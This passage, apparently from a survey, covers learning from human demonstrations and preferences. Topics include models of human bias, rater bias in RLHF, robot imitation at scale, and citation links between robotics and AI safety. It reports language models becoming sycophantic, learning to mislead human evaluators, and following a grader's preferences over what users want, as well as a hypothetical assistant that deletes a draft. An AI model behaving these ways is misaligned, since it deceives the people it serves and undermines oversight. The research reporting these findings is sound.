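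Evans and colleagues built two common failings into their model: false beliefs and inconsistency over time. To model inconsistency, they count a reward $d$ days away at only $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ measures impatience. With $k=1$, \$100 in 30 days is worth \$3.23 today and \$110 in 31 days is worth \$3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, \$110 tomorrow is worth only \$55, so she takes the \$100.

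In one test, a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. The new model assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café, because it could explain the doughnuts as temptation. Human judges reasoned similarly. In an experiment with 120 people, one group saw someone who usually chose the café turn off at the doughnut shop, and rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. But the new model could infer temptation only because the researchers had built it in. It would still mistake any failing they had left out for a preference or for noise.

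Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show how an assistant can do harm by misexplaining a person's mistake. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, underestimates the work by expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline despite working through the night. An assistant that attributes this to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that she can do it again.

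To try to learn such biases from data, Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators who moved around small grids to collect rewards. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and half were also noisy. A neural network learned how each demonstrator planned, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 demonstrators.

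| How the network modelled the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| As a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| As noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from other tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned together with the rewards, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect if behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors. Learning the demonstrator's bias helped once the researchers supplied some outside knowledge. The networks planned only approximately, so they scored about 87% with a perfect demonstrator, compared with 98% for an exact planner. That comparison slightly understates the networks' performance, though, since the same exact planner scored only 9% when the demonstrator was noisy.

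According to *Human irrationality* (2021), someone who errs can reveal more about her preferences than a perfect decision-maker, if we know how she errs. For example, if two prizes are both close to a dangerous hole, a rational person stays away from both, so her behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more.

### Choices, corrections and regret

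Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, widened the kinds of behaviour that a robot can learn from. They treat each human act as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal C$, where each option corresponds to some robot behaviour $\psi(c)$:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}} .$$

A person comparing two options chooses from a set of two, while a teacher giving a demonstration chooses from every path they could have shown. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen stopping over whatever the robot was about to do. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of what someone prefers, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

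This puts very different kinds of feedback on one scale, but $\beta$ still has to account for all human error. The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a woman hands the robot a chipped cup because the others are in the dishwasher, a robot that treats every cup as available will infer that she likes chipped ones. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes ranged from harmless to very harmful.

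Sometimes a robot cannot represent what a person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. Height above the table isn't among the features the robot can learn about. An ordinary program would attribute the push to one of those features and change the robot's behaviour in a way she never asked for.

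Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate $\beta$ along with the goal $\theta$. For each push $u$, it updates a joint belief:

$$b'(\theta,\beta) \;\propto\; P(u \mid \theta,\beta)\; b(\theta,\beta).$$

If some goal explains the push well, high values of $\beta$ become more likely and the robot learns from the push. If no goal explains it well, low values become more likely. At low values, a push gives little information about any goal, so the robot changes its behaviour less. With this method, the robot can detect that it has failed to understand the push, but it can't determine what the person meant.

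Bobu and colleagues point out that checking whether any of a robot's possible goals explains a person's push can fail when there are many goals, because one may fit fairly well by accident. This is a serious obstacle for language models. If raters favor flattery, a large reward network can fit their ratings well, so the bias would look like a clear preference and the check would not flag it.

Bradley Knox, one of the developers of TAMER, and colleagues questioned what people judge when they compare two clips. The usual formula assumes that they add up the rewards in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they judge *regret*, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. With $A^*(s,a)$ for the advantage of an action over the best one available (zero at most), the regret of a clip is

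$$-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose a robot gets a reward of $-1$ for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to $-2$, so the usual formula predicts an even split. But each step away adds two steps to the robot's path, one to take it and one to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has none. With $\beta = 1$, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

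The regret model fitted real people's choices better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) adds that many researchers collect human preferences and then interpret them with the older formula, so what they call a reward may be an advantage. But computing regret requires knowing the best behaviour, which the learner is trying to find. The distinction probably matters little for a chatbot, because raters compare finished answers. It would matter more for an agent whose raters see only part of a long task.

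### How accurate must the model of people be?

No model of human error will be exact, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy distorts the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved, alongside a more encouraging result, that when actions are continuous, an adversary can design an arbitrarily small human bias that still throws the inferred reward far off. The construction is artificial because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

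The encouraging result assumes that a choice which has become less likely as some reward rises does not become more likely again as it rises further. In its exact form, this condition involves a constant $c$ that measures how sharply choices distinguish one reward from another. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(\text{true behaviour}\,\Vert\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big],$$

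where $D$ is the KL divergence. A better model of people therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The ten people who played it tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which could mislead a program trying to work out where the pad was. The program's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers made its model of the player less like a near-perfect pilot and more like these players.

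The bound also holds for the flattery example, but it does not rule out a reversed ranking. The divergence between the raters' choices and the assumed ones is only 0.12. With $c = 0.235$, the bound on the squared error is 1.04, and the actual squared error is 1, because the inferred gap is $-0.5$ instead of $+0.5$. When two answers are close in quality, a modest error is enough to reverse their ranking.

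Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the assumed model of human choice still lead to correct conclusions. Under the noisy-rationality model, the inferred reward still recommends the best behaviour as long as people choose the best action most often. If the flattery bonus were 0.3 instead of 1, raters would pick B 55% of the time and the inferred order would still be correct. To rank all possible policies correctly, and not just find the best one, the model can be wrong only about the value of $\beta$.

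Their later paper measures how large the errors can get. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a program that is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future can infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one. To see how, take any reward $R$ and any function $\Phi$ of the state, and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + 0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

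Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 behaves identically under $R$ and $R'$, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next. With a discount factor of 0.98, $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ is left over at each step. This remainder can be large because nothing limits the size of $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, entering that state earns 10 extra points. A similar result holds for small mistakes about how the person's actions change the world.

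Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. But their theorem shows only that some rewards would be badly misread, not that typical ones would be. They suggest that ruling out strange rewards in advance might avoid the problem, provided this doesn't exclude the true reward. The result about discounting has little direct bearing on raters who compare whole answers, because those comparisons involve no discounting. However, the condition that the best option must also be the most popular one does apply to these raters.

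### What raters reward in language models

Developers often check ratings by measuring how often people agree. When OpenAI researchers began training language models on preferences, they asked people to pick the best of four texts. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with their paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task (guessing would give 25%). A later OpenAI project on summaries gave raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and direct contact with the researchers. When comparing pairs of summaries, these raters agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% among the researchers themselves. InstructGPT's raters, who were selected partly for agreeing with the researchers, agreed with one another 73% of the time.

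These figures measure consistency, so they do not reveal a bias that raters share. If each rater picks the more popular answer 84% of the time, two raters will agree on about 73% of pairs, whether or not the popular answer is right. Selecting raters who agree with the researchers also passes on any bias the researchers have.

Some biases are now well documented. Hosking and colleagues, cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, found that people tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants showed *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. They also found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward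 models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because the updated model was too flattering. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Small trials with users had looked good, as one would expect if those users shared the bias towards flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

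Training a model on human ratings can also make its raters less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the texts and 18 on the programs. Assuming a fixed bias, as in the flattery example, is therefore optimistic, because the policy can learn new ways to exploit its raters' limits.

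A reward model can learn the wrong feature even when raters make no mistakes. Jeremy Tien and colleagues showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated robot tasks in which they knew the true reward and generated the preferences from it. The learned rewards predicted unseen preferences almost perfectly, yet policies trained on them did badly. Irrelevant features that correlated with good behaviour made the problem worse, and so did random errors in the preferences and missing information about the state. As with the driver in the brake-light problem, low error on held-out examples did not prevent failure, because optimisation led the policy into situations where the irrelevant feature no longer accompanied good behaviour.

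In language models, length is the best-known feature of this kind. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that rewarding length alone could reproduce most of RLHF's improvement in the settings they studied. Raters may prefer longer answers, or longer answers may just tend to have other qualities that raters like, and it is often impossible to tell which from the comparisons alone.

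A model may also learn to seek the grader's approval, whatever the grader prefers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. The researchers had planted the conflict, and the versions came from a single run, but the result suggests that telling a model what users really want may not undo a grader's bias, since the model can have that information and still follow the grader.

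### Teachers who see results, and raters who do not

A person training a robot with COACH or correcting its arm saw the next attempt within seconds. If the robot had learned the wrong thing from her praise, she could notice and respond differently. InstructGPT's contractors ranked finished answers, and the training took place afterwards. Raters may later see a newer model's answers, but usually nothing connects those answers to their labels. A rater whose preference for confident answers helped make a model overconfident has no way of finding out.

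Raters' direct contact with researchers in the summary project was a partial substitute. It let raters learn what the researchers wanted, but not what the model had learned. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Glaese and colleagues had raters judge answers against one written rule at a time, which makes raters less likely to let a good overall impression determine every rating.

Raters who never see the effect of their answers are also poorly placed to teach in the way that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example requires, by choosing whatever will inform the learner best. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Milli and Dragan showing that a learner does worse if it assumes people are teaching when they are simply answering than if it makes the opposite mistake. It is therefore safer for the learner to assume that these raters are simply answering.

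The learner can query people in a limited way, because software can choose which pairs of answers they see. It usually chooses pairs whose ranking is uncertain, such as those on which several reward models disagree. Bıyık and colleagues improved on this by avoiding questions that people cannot answer, but their robot arm still relied on the noisy-rationality model. Neither approach looks for bias. If raters are swayed by flattery, reward models trained on their choices will all score flattery highly, and without disagreement between the models, the software has no reason to select pairs that test for this bias.

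A developer could test for a bias directly by showing raters the same answer with and without a compliment. If the compliment is worth one point to them, they will choose the flattering version 73% of the time instead of 50%, and the developer can subtract that point from the reward. This resembles a feature query, in which a robot asks whether some aspect of the task matters, and Shah and colleagues' use of tasks with known rewards. It works only for a bias that someone already suspects. Someone also has to decide that the extra point is a mistake, because some raters may simply enjoy the compliment, and their ratings would look the same as those of raters it misled.

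## Robots trained on very large sets of demonstrations

Pomerleau's van learned from five minutes of driving, and many later robots learned from a few dozen demonstrations. Since about 2016, roboticists have been using larger datasets to test whether these systems failed only because they had too little data. Some now train a single network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and on far more video of people.

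### How cloning came back

In 2016 engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a network to steer a real car from camera images, as Pomerleau had done with ALVINN. Two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right, recorded roughly the view from a car that had drifted, and the engineers adjusted the steering labels for those images so that the network would learn to steer back. Pomerleau had computed such views from geometry.

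For robot arms, the main obstacle was the cost of collecting demonstrations. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues presented ALOHA, a relatively cheap set of arms for teleoperation. A person moves two "leader" arms by hand, and two "follower" arms copy them. They trained a policy called ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) on the recorded movements, and it learned each task from about 50 demonstrations.

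*Action chunking* means predicting many future actions at once and carrying them out before predicting again. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes an experiment in which demonstrations averaged 514 steps and ACT carried out 100 actions per prediction. ACT therefore needed about six predictions for the task instead of 514.

This shortens the effective horizon, but that alone doesn't improve the quadratic bound. With chunks of $k$ actions, a policy makes $T/k$ decisions. If each action has its own chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, a chunk goes wrong with a probability of up to $k\varepsilon$, and a bad chunk can cost $k$ steps. The bound is then

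$$\left(\frac{T}{k}\right)^2 \cdot k\varepsilon \cdot k = T^2\varepsilon ,$$

the same as before. Chunking helps because the actions within a chunk are not separate gambles. The policy chooses them together from one view of the scene, so it does not react to the unfamiliar views that its own small deviations produce. The price is that the arm moves blindly in the meantime. At 30 steps a second, ACT won't notice for up to 3.3 seconds that the ball has rolled away.

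Another improvement dealt with ambiguous demonstrations, such as those that pass a vase on different sides. *Diffusion policies* avoid averaging the two routes by starting from random numbers and turning them into a sequence of actions in several steps. *Flow matching*, a close relative, is easy to write down. Training mixes a demonstrated action sequence $x$ with random noise $n$,

$$x^\tau = \tau x + (1-\tau)\,n ,$$

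and teaches the network to predict the direction $x - n$, which leads from the noise to the demonstration. In use, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions. At first they point between the two routes. Once the sample has moved slightly to one side, the route on that side becomes the more likely target, and the remaining steps lead there.

*Vision-language-action models* join such an action generator to a network that has already learned about images and language from the web. One of the best known, $\pi_{0.5}$ from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 4.1 billion adjustable weights and was trained on data from many kinds of robot. A user gives it instructions in words.

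### One task, 12 to 200 demonstrations

Cowling compared four policies on one simple task, putting a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. One person demonstrated the task by using a leader arm to move a robot arm built from a few hundred dollars' worth of parts. Each entry in the table is the success rate over 20 to 50 attempts.

| Policy | Earlier training on robot data | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
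|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | None | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Large, from many robots | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model | Shared by hobbyists and laboratories | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | None | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

Earlier training on other robots helped a lot with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but with 100 or more, ACT did at least as well without it. With 25 or more demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ nearly always reached the ball, and most of its failures happened while grasping or carrying the ball.

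The experiment can't show whether $\pi_{0.5}$ had reached its limit. Cowling trained every version of a policy for the same number of steps, so the version trained on 200 demonstrations used each one about 17 times less often than the version trained on 12. The scores are also noisy. When Cowling tested the same trained network twice on ten ball positions, the two results differed by two successes on average.

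The operator usually waited before moving, for a median of 2.8 seconds, and this flaw in the recordings had a larger effect than most increases in their number. Diffusion Policy learned to wait too, and the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the wait from the same demonstrations, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. (The table shows the results after this cut.) With SmolVLA, which was trained on the uncut recordings, the arm never started in 94 of 200 attempts.

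The length of the chunks may explain part of this. Diffusion Policy predicted 48 actions at a time, or 1.6 seconds. Most demonstrations began with the arm still for longer than that, so the correct prediction for the first frames was to stay still for the whole chunk. ACT's chunks were long enough to include the first movement, and its arm always started. But $\pi_{0.5}$ predicted only 50 actions and never froze, which Cowling could not explain.

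More demonstrations with the same idle opening would not have helped. Cowling also cites Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that a policy's success in new settings depends more on the number of different environments and objects in its training data than on the number of demonstrations with each.

### Familiar scenes and unfamiliar goals

Large models can still rely on the wrong cues, as ALVINN did with the ditch. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that in simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$ had a success rate of 86.5% when researchers changed the appearance of objects and 96.4% when they changed the wording of instructions. In both cases, the movements it had learned for a familiar scene could still work. But on Hard-62, a set of hard tasks, its success rate was 5.3%.

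A method that steers the model's actions raised this to 20.6%, so $\pi_{0.5}$ had some useful skills it wasn't using. In the wider tests, steering helped mainly when the robot had to go to a different place or pursue a different goal. It usually made performance slightly worse on the changes $\pi_{0.5}$ already handled well.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports a small experiment with a real robot that tested handling an object separately from working out which object to handle. $\pi_{0.5}$ put an aubergine on a plate in four of five trials when the instruction named the aubergine, but in none of five when the instruction described it as an ingredient of ratatouille. Over four such pairs of tasks, success fell from 95% to zero. The model was trained on so much web text and so many images that it probably has the necessary knowledge, but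 learning to copy movements evidently did not teach it to use that knowledge when choosing an object.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence's next models were trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, but its researchers still found they needed on-policy data. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a method called RECAP to improve $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model. RECAP combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and with corrections from people who take over when it goes wrong, as in HG-DAgger.

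A person marks each attempt as a success or failure. A second network $V$ then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, counted as a negative number. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt has a large extra cost. RECAP judges an action by whether it brought success closer than expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t) .$$

Suppose the robot predicts that it needs 100 more steps to fold a shirt. If 50 steps later it predicts that it needs 40 more, it is 10 steps ahead of its first prediction, and $A_t = -50 - 40 + 100 = 10$. If it drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and then predicts that it needs 70 more, $A_t = -50 - 70 + 100 = -20$.

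The robot model then trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra line of text that labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In use, the model always receives the positive label, so it imitates the actions in its data that led to faster success, including some that no person demonstrated.

Training on the robot's own attempts and corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for both making espresso and folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Success rates exceeded 90% on all tasks except folding varied laundry.

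Some of this improvement needed no corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successes per hour rose by half over both rounds. In another test, the robot often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

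Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful for large mistakes but not enough on their own. Taking over interrupts the task, even experts do it inconsistently, and the corrections do little to make the robot faster. Yet RECAP labels every human correction as positive, which assumes that the expert always acts well. Roboticists had questioned this assumption about teachers since the 1990s. People also still have to judge the robot's attempts and reset the scene.

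Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, have software supply the corrections instead. A recording of a failed attempt contains what the robot did but not what it should have done. Their method, DGAC (Dynamics-Guided Action Correction), works that out in five steps:

1. Take a moment from a failed attempt.
2. Find a moment in a successful attempt that looks similar and was about equally far from success.
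3. Generate several new action sequences for the failed moment, using the successful one as a guide.
4. Predict the result of each with a learned model of how scenes change, and score it with a learned measure of progress.
5. Use the best sequence as a training example.

The robot started with 25 demonstrations of each task and made 20 attempts in each of two rounds. On five tasks with a mobile robot, average success rose from 41.3% to 76.0% and then to 85.3%. Including two more tasks on a different arm, the average rose from 40% to 81%. The method also raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s average success on the first five tasks from 62.7% after ordinary fine-tuning to 88.0%.

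To check the corrections, Chen and colleagues put the robot back into 30 failed situations. The highest-scoring sequence led to success in 19 of them, the middle one in 10 and the lowest in 1. The choice of correction also mattered in training. When they picked corrections at random, the trained robot succeeded 52.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% when it was trained with no corrections.

DGAC works best near the path of a successful attempt. It found usable corrections in all 14 failed attempts with small deviations, typically under 3 centimetres, but in only 10 of 15 with larger ones. In attempts that nothing could have saved, it accepted 18% of the recorded moments after the error as training examples. These made up only about 7% of all corrections, but they treated hopeless situations as recoverable. A human teacher labelling a robot's mistakes from a video might make the same error.

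### Turning human video into robot data

DGAC predicts results and measures progress with models first trained on video of people. Such video is far more plentiful than teleoperated demonstrations, but it lacks motor commands and shows human bodies, which differ from the robot's.

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes one solution, a system called Phantom that removes the person's arm from each video frame and draws a robot arm in its place. Policies trained only on these edited videos succeeded in up to 92% of attempts at tasks such as sweeping. DGAC's models instead represent both people and robots by wrist position and how far the hand is closed, which leaves out the fingers.

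That is too little information for a robot hand with fingers. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary video, such as an internet clip of someone whisking, and reconstructs the hand and the object in three dimensions. Software then tries many movements of a robot hand in a physics simulator and refines those that best follow the reconstructed motion without breaking the laws of physics.

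Small errors in the reconstruction can make this fail. If the reconstruction places the whisk slightly too far from the fingers, the simulated hand drops it at once. Paliwal and colleagues therefore start by holding the object in mid-air for a few extra steps while the robot hand finds a grip. They also push the object at random so that precarious grips fail, and penalise missed pick-ups. In simulation, these changes raised the share of successful conversions from 25% to 71%.

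The earlier method had already succeeded 72% of the time on clean recordings made with motion-capture equipment. The two sets contain different tasks, but the gap suggests that working out what the person did was a bigger obstacle than fitting it to another hand. Argall and colleagues call these two steps the record mapping and the embodiment mapping.

Paliwal and colleagues ran ten of the converted movements on real robot hands, after aligning the starting positions themselves. The hands only replayed fixed movements, so a policy would still have to learn from them how to respond when something changes. Useful video is also scarcer than it looks. Of 2,000 clips from a collection meant to show hands handling objects, only 187 contained meaningful handling, and 83 (about 4%) were good enough to reconstruct.

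Other researchers try to make the network learn what different bodies have in common. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) trains a model to predict one person's video of a task from another person's video of it. The room and the hands differ, so the model has to rely on what the two performances share. Calinon and Billard similarly used variation between demonstrations to find out what matters.

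GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented on 9 November 2026, uses human video on the largest scale so far. It is a *world action model*, which predicts upcoming camera images together with the robot's actions. A video of a person shows what happens next, so the model can learn from it without anyone first converting it into robot movements.

NVIDIA's training data consisted of about 403,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation, according to Yi (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. As NVIDIA added more human video, average progress on 72 real robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

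On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without a demonstration, 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total. In another test, a robot learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it only by watching people do so, and succeeded in 65% of attempts, though it still needed general data on how its own body moves. These are NVIDIA's own tests, and as Yi points out, they don't establish that the model can work reliably in a factory for long periods.

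Human video may be useful for reasons beyond its quantity. When Chen and colleagues trained DGAC's models on the same amount of robot teleoperation instead, the final success rate was 61.3%, compared with 85.3% with human video. They suggest that the videos show a wider range of objects and homes, though the two datasets also differ in camera angle and tasks.

### Methods from language models

These robots are now trained in a similar way to InstructGPT, with broad pretraining, then fine-tuning on demonstrations, then reinforcement learning. Some of the techniques have been harder to transfer. Amin and colleagues describe work by Zijian Zhang and colleagues (2024), who used direct preference optimisation to improve a robot's pick-and-place skills. People chose between the robot's own attempts instead of between a language model's answers.

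DPO needs the probability that the policy assigns to each action. A model that produces actions as tokens provides this directly, as a chatbot does, but a flow-matching model does not. RECAP uses a text label instead, so it doesn't need this probability. In a comparison on T-shirts and shorts, RECAP also produced far more successes per hour than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

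Cowling had a similar experience with low-rank adaptation, which saves computing resources when fine-tuning language models by training only a small number of added weights. When Cowling trained added weights equal to 0.07% of the model's total, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts at the ball task. It succeeded in 130 of 200 when Cowling instead trained the part of the model that generates actions. Low-rank adaptation did better with a higher learning rate in one small trial, so the settings may have caused the poor result.

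Language models can also control robots directly. *LEAF* (2026) tested general-purpose agents on robot tasks with deliberate complications. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50% of cases on the first attempt and in 86.7% within three attempts. The agent probably learned something from its failures. Three independent attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time if every case had even odds, but less often if some cases were much harder than others, as they were here.

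Speed remains a problem. In another test that Yi describes, Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to choose an action, whereas a small version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds. NVIDIA therefore combines the two kinds of model. A reasoning model plans the task, checks progress and deals with problems such as a dropped part, while GR00T 2 handles the movements. In repeated toy assembly, this raised the number of successes out of 100 from between 71 and 84 to 97 or 98.

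Agents can also write programs for robots. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) calls this approach "agentic robotics". An agent can now write some of the checks and branches that factories in Lozano-Perez's time needed a programmer to write. Cléo, an agent from late 2026, trains robot skills in simulation without any human demonstration of the particular task.

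## How the lessons travelled between the fields

Roboticists now borrow openly from language models. Borrowing in the other direction is harder to document because much of it happened through people who changed fields. Reference lists are the easiest evidence to check, and the participants' careers and accounts provide some further evidence.

### What the landmark papers cite

Five papers lead from early writing on AI safety to language models trained on human judgements. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five research problems about preventing accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained game players and simulated robots on comparisons made by people. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed reward models as a general way to make machines act as their users intend in *Scalable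 agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues improved it for summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

The table shows which of seven earlier works each paper cites: Argall and colleagues' survey, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's work on the correspondence problem, DAgger, Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper on apprenticeship learning, TAMER, and the preference-learning papers by Akrour and by Wilson.

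| Paper | Cites, of the seven |
|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | DAgger |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | TAMER, Akrour, Wilson |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Argall, Abbeel and Ng, TAMER, Akrour |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | None |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | DAgger |

That makes nine citations out of a possible 35, and none of them is to Nehaniv and Dautenhahn.

A paper can cite earlier work without taking up its main lesson. Amodei and colleagues cite DAgger in discussing safe exploration, as an example of learning from an expert's near-optimal behaviour so that the machine has less need to explore. But DAgger works by letting the learner act and make mistakes. Their chapter on distribution shift, where DAgger's lesson belongs, omits that lesson. It mostly treats the training data and the data met in use as two fixed distributions, whereas in DAgger's problem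 the learner's own actions cause the shift. Stiennon and colleagues do cite DAgger for its main point, that a model trained on human text can get worse when it continues from text it has generated.

Leike and colleagues give four reasons for preferring reward models to imitation. Demonstrations need experts, an expert's actions reveal little of the thinking behind them, goals may generalise better than behaviour, and an imitator can hardly outperform its teacher. They do not list compounding error, although they cite one of Pomerleau's papers on ALVINN.

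These counts have limits. The five papers are not independent, because Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote four of them and the fifth shares three authors with the 2017 paper. The lists therefore largely reflect what one circle of people had read. Choosing a different seven works would also change the results, and authors rarely cite what they picked up in a course or a conversation. Three of the five papers cite Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning, and the same three cite the two-player game in which only the human knows the goal. Christiano and colleagues say their method of choosing which clips to show people is similar to one that Daniel and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2014.

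In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues credited RLHF to the 2017 and 2020 papers, so readers of their InstructGPT paper have to follow the references in those papers to find robotics work such as Akrour's or DAgger. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues start from RLHF as the existing method and try to simplify it.

### People who worked in both fields

The personal links between the fields are closer than one would guess from the reference lists. Stuart Russell, who had raised the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 1998, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Two of his co-authors on the paper about the two-player game, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, were roboticists.

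After working on the helicopter at Stanford, Abbeel moved to Berkeley, where he supervised John Schulman's doctorate. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The two worked on teaching a robot to tie knots from demonstrations. In 2015 they and three colleagues published trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues, trained their language models with its successor, PPO, which Schulman developed at OpenAI. These algorithms are among the clearest inheritances from robot control, but they maximise a reward and don't involve learning from a teacher.

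Dragan trained in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, ran a laboratory for human-robot interaction at Berkeley, and later went to Google DeepMind to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. In 2020, before that move, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI suggested collecting richer feedback than comparisons, citing her paper with Jeon and Milli on what people's choices reveal. Bradley Knox wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Texas on learning from human-generated reward, and a decade later questioned how people's preferences are interpreted in RLHF.

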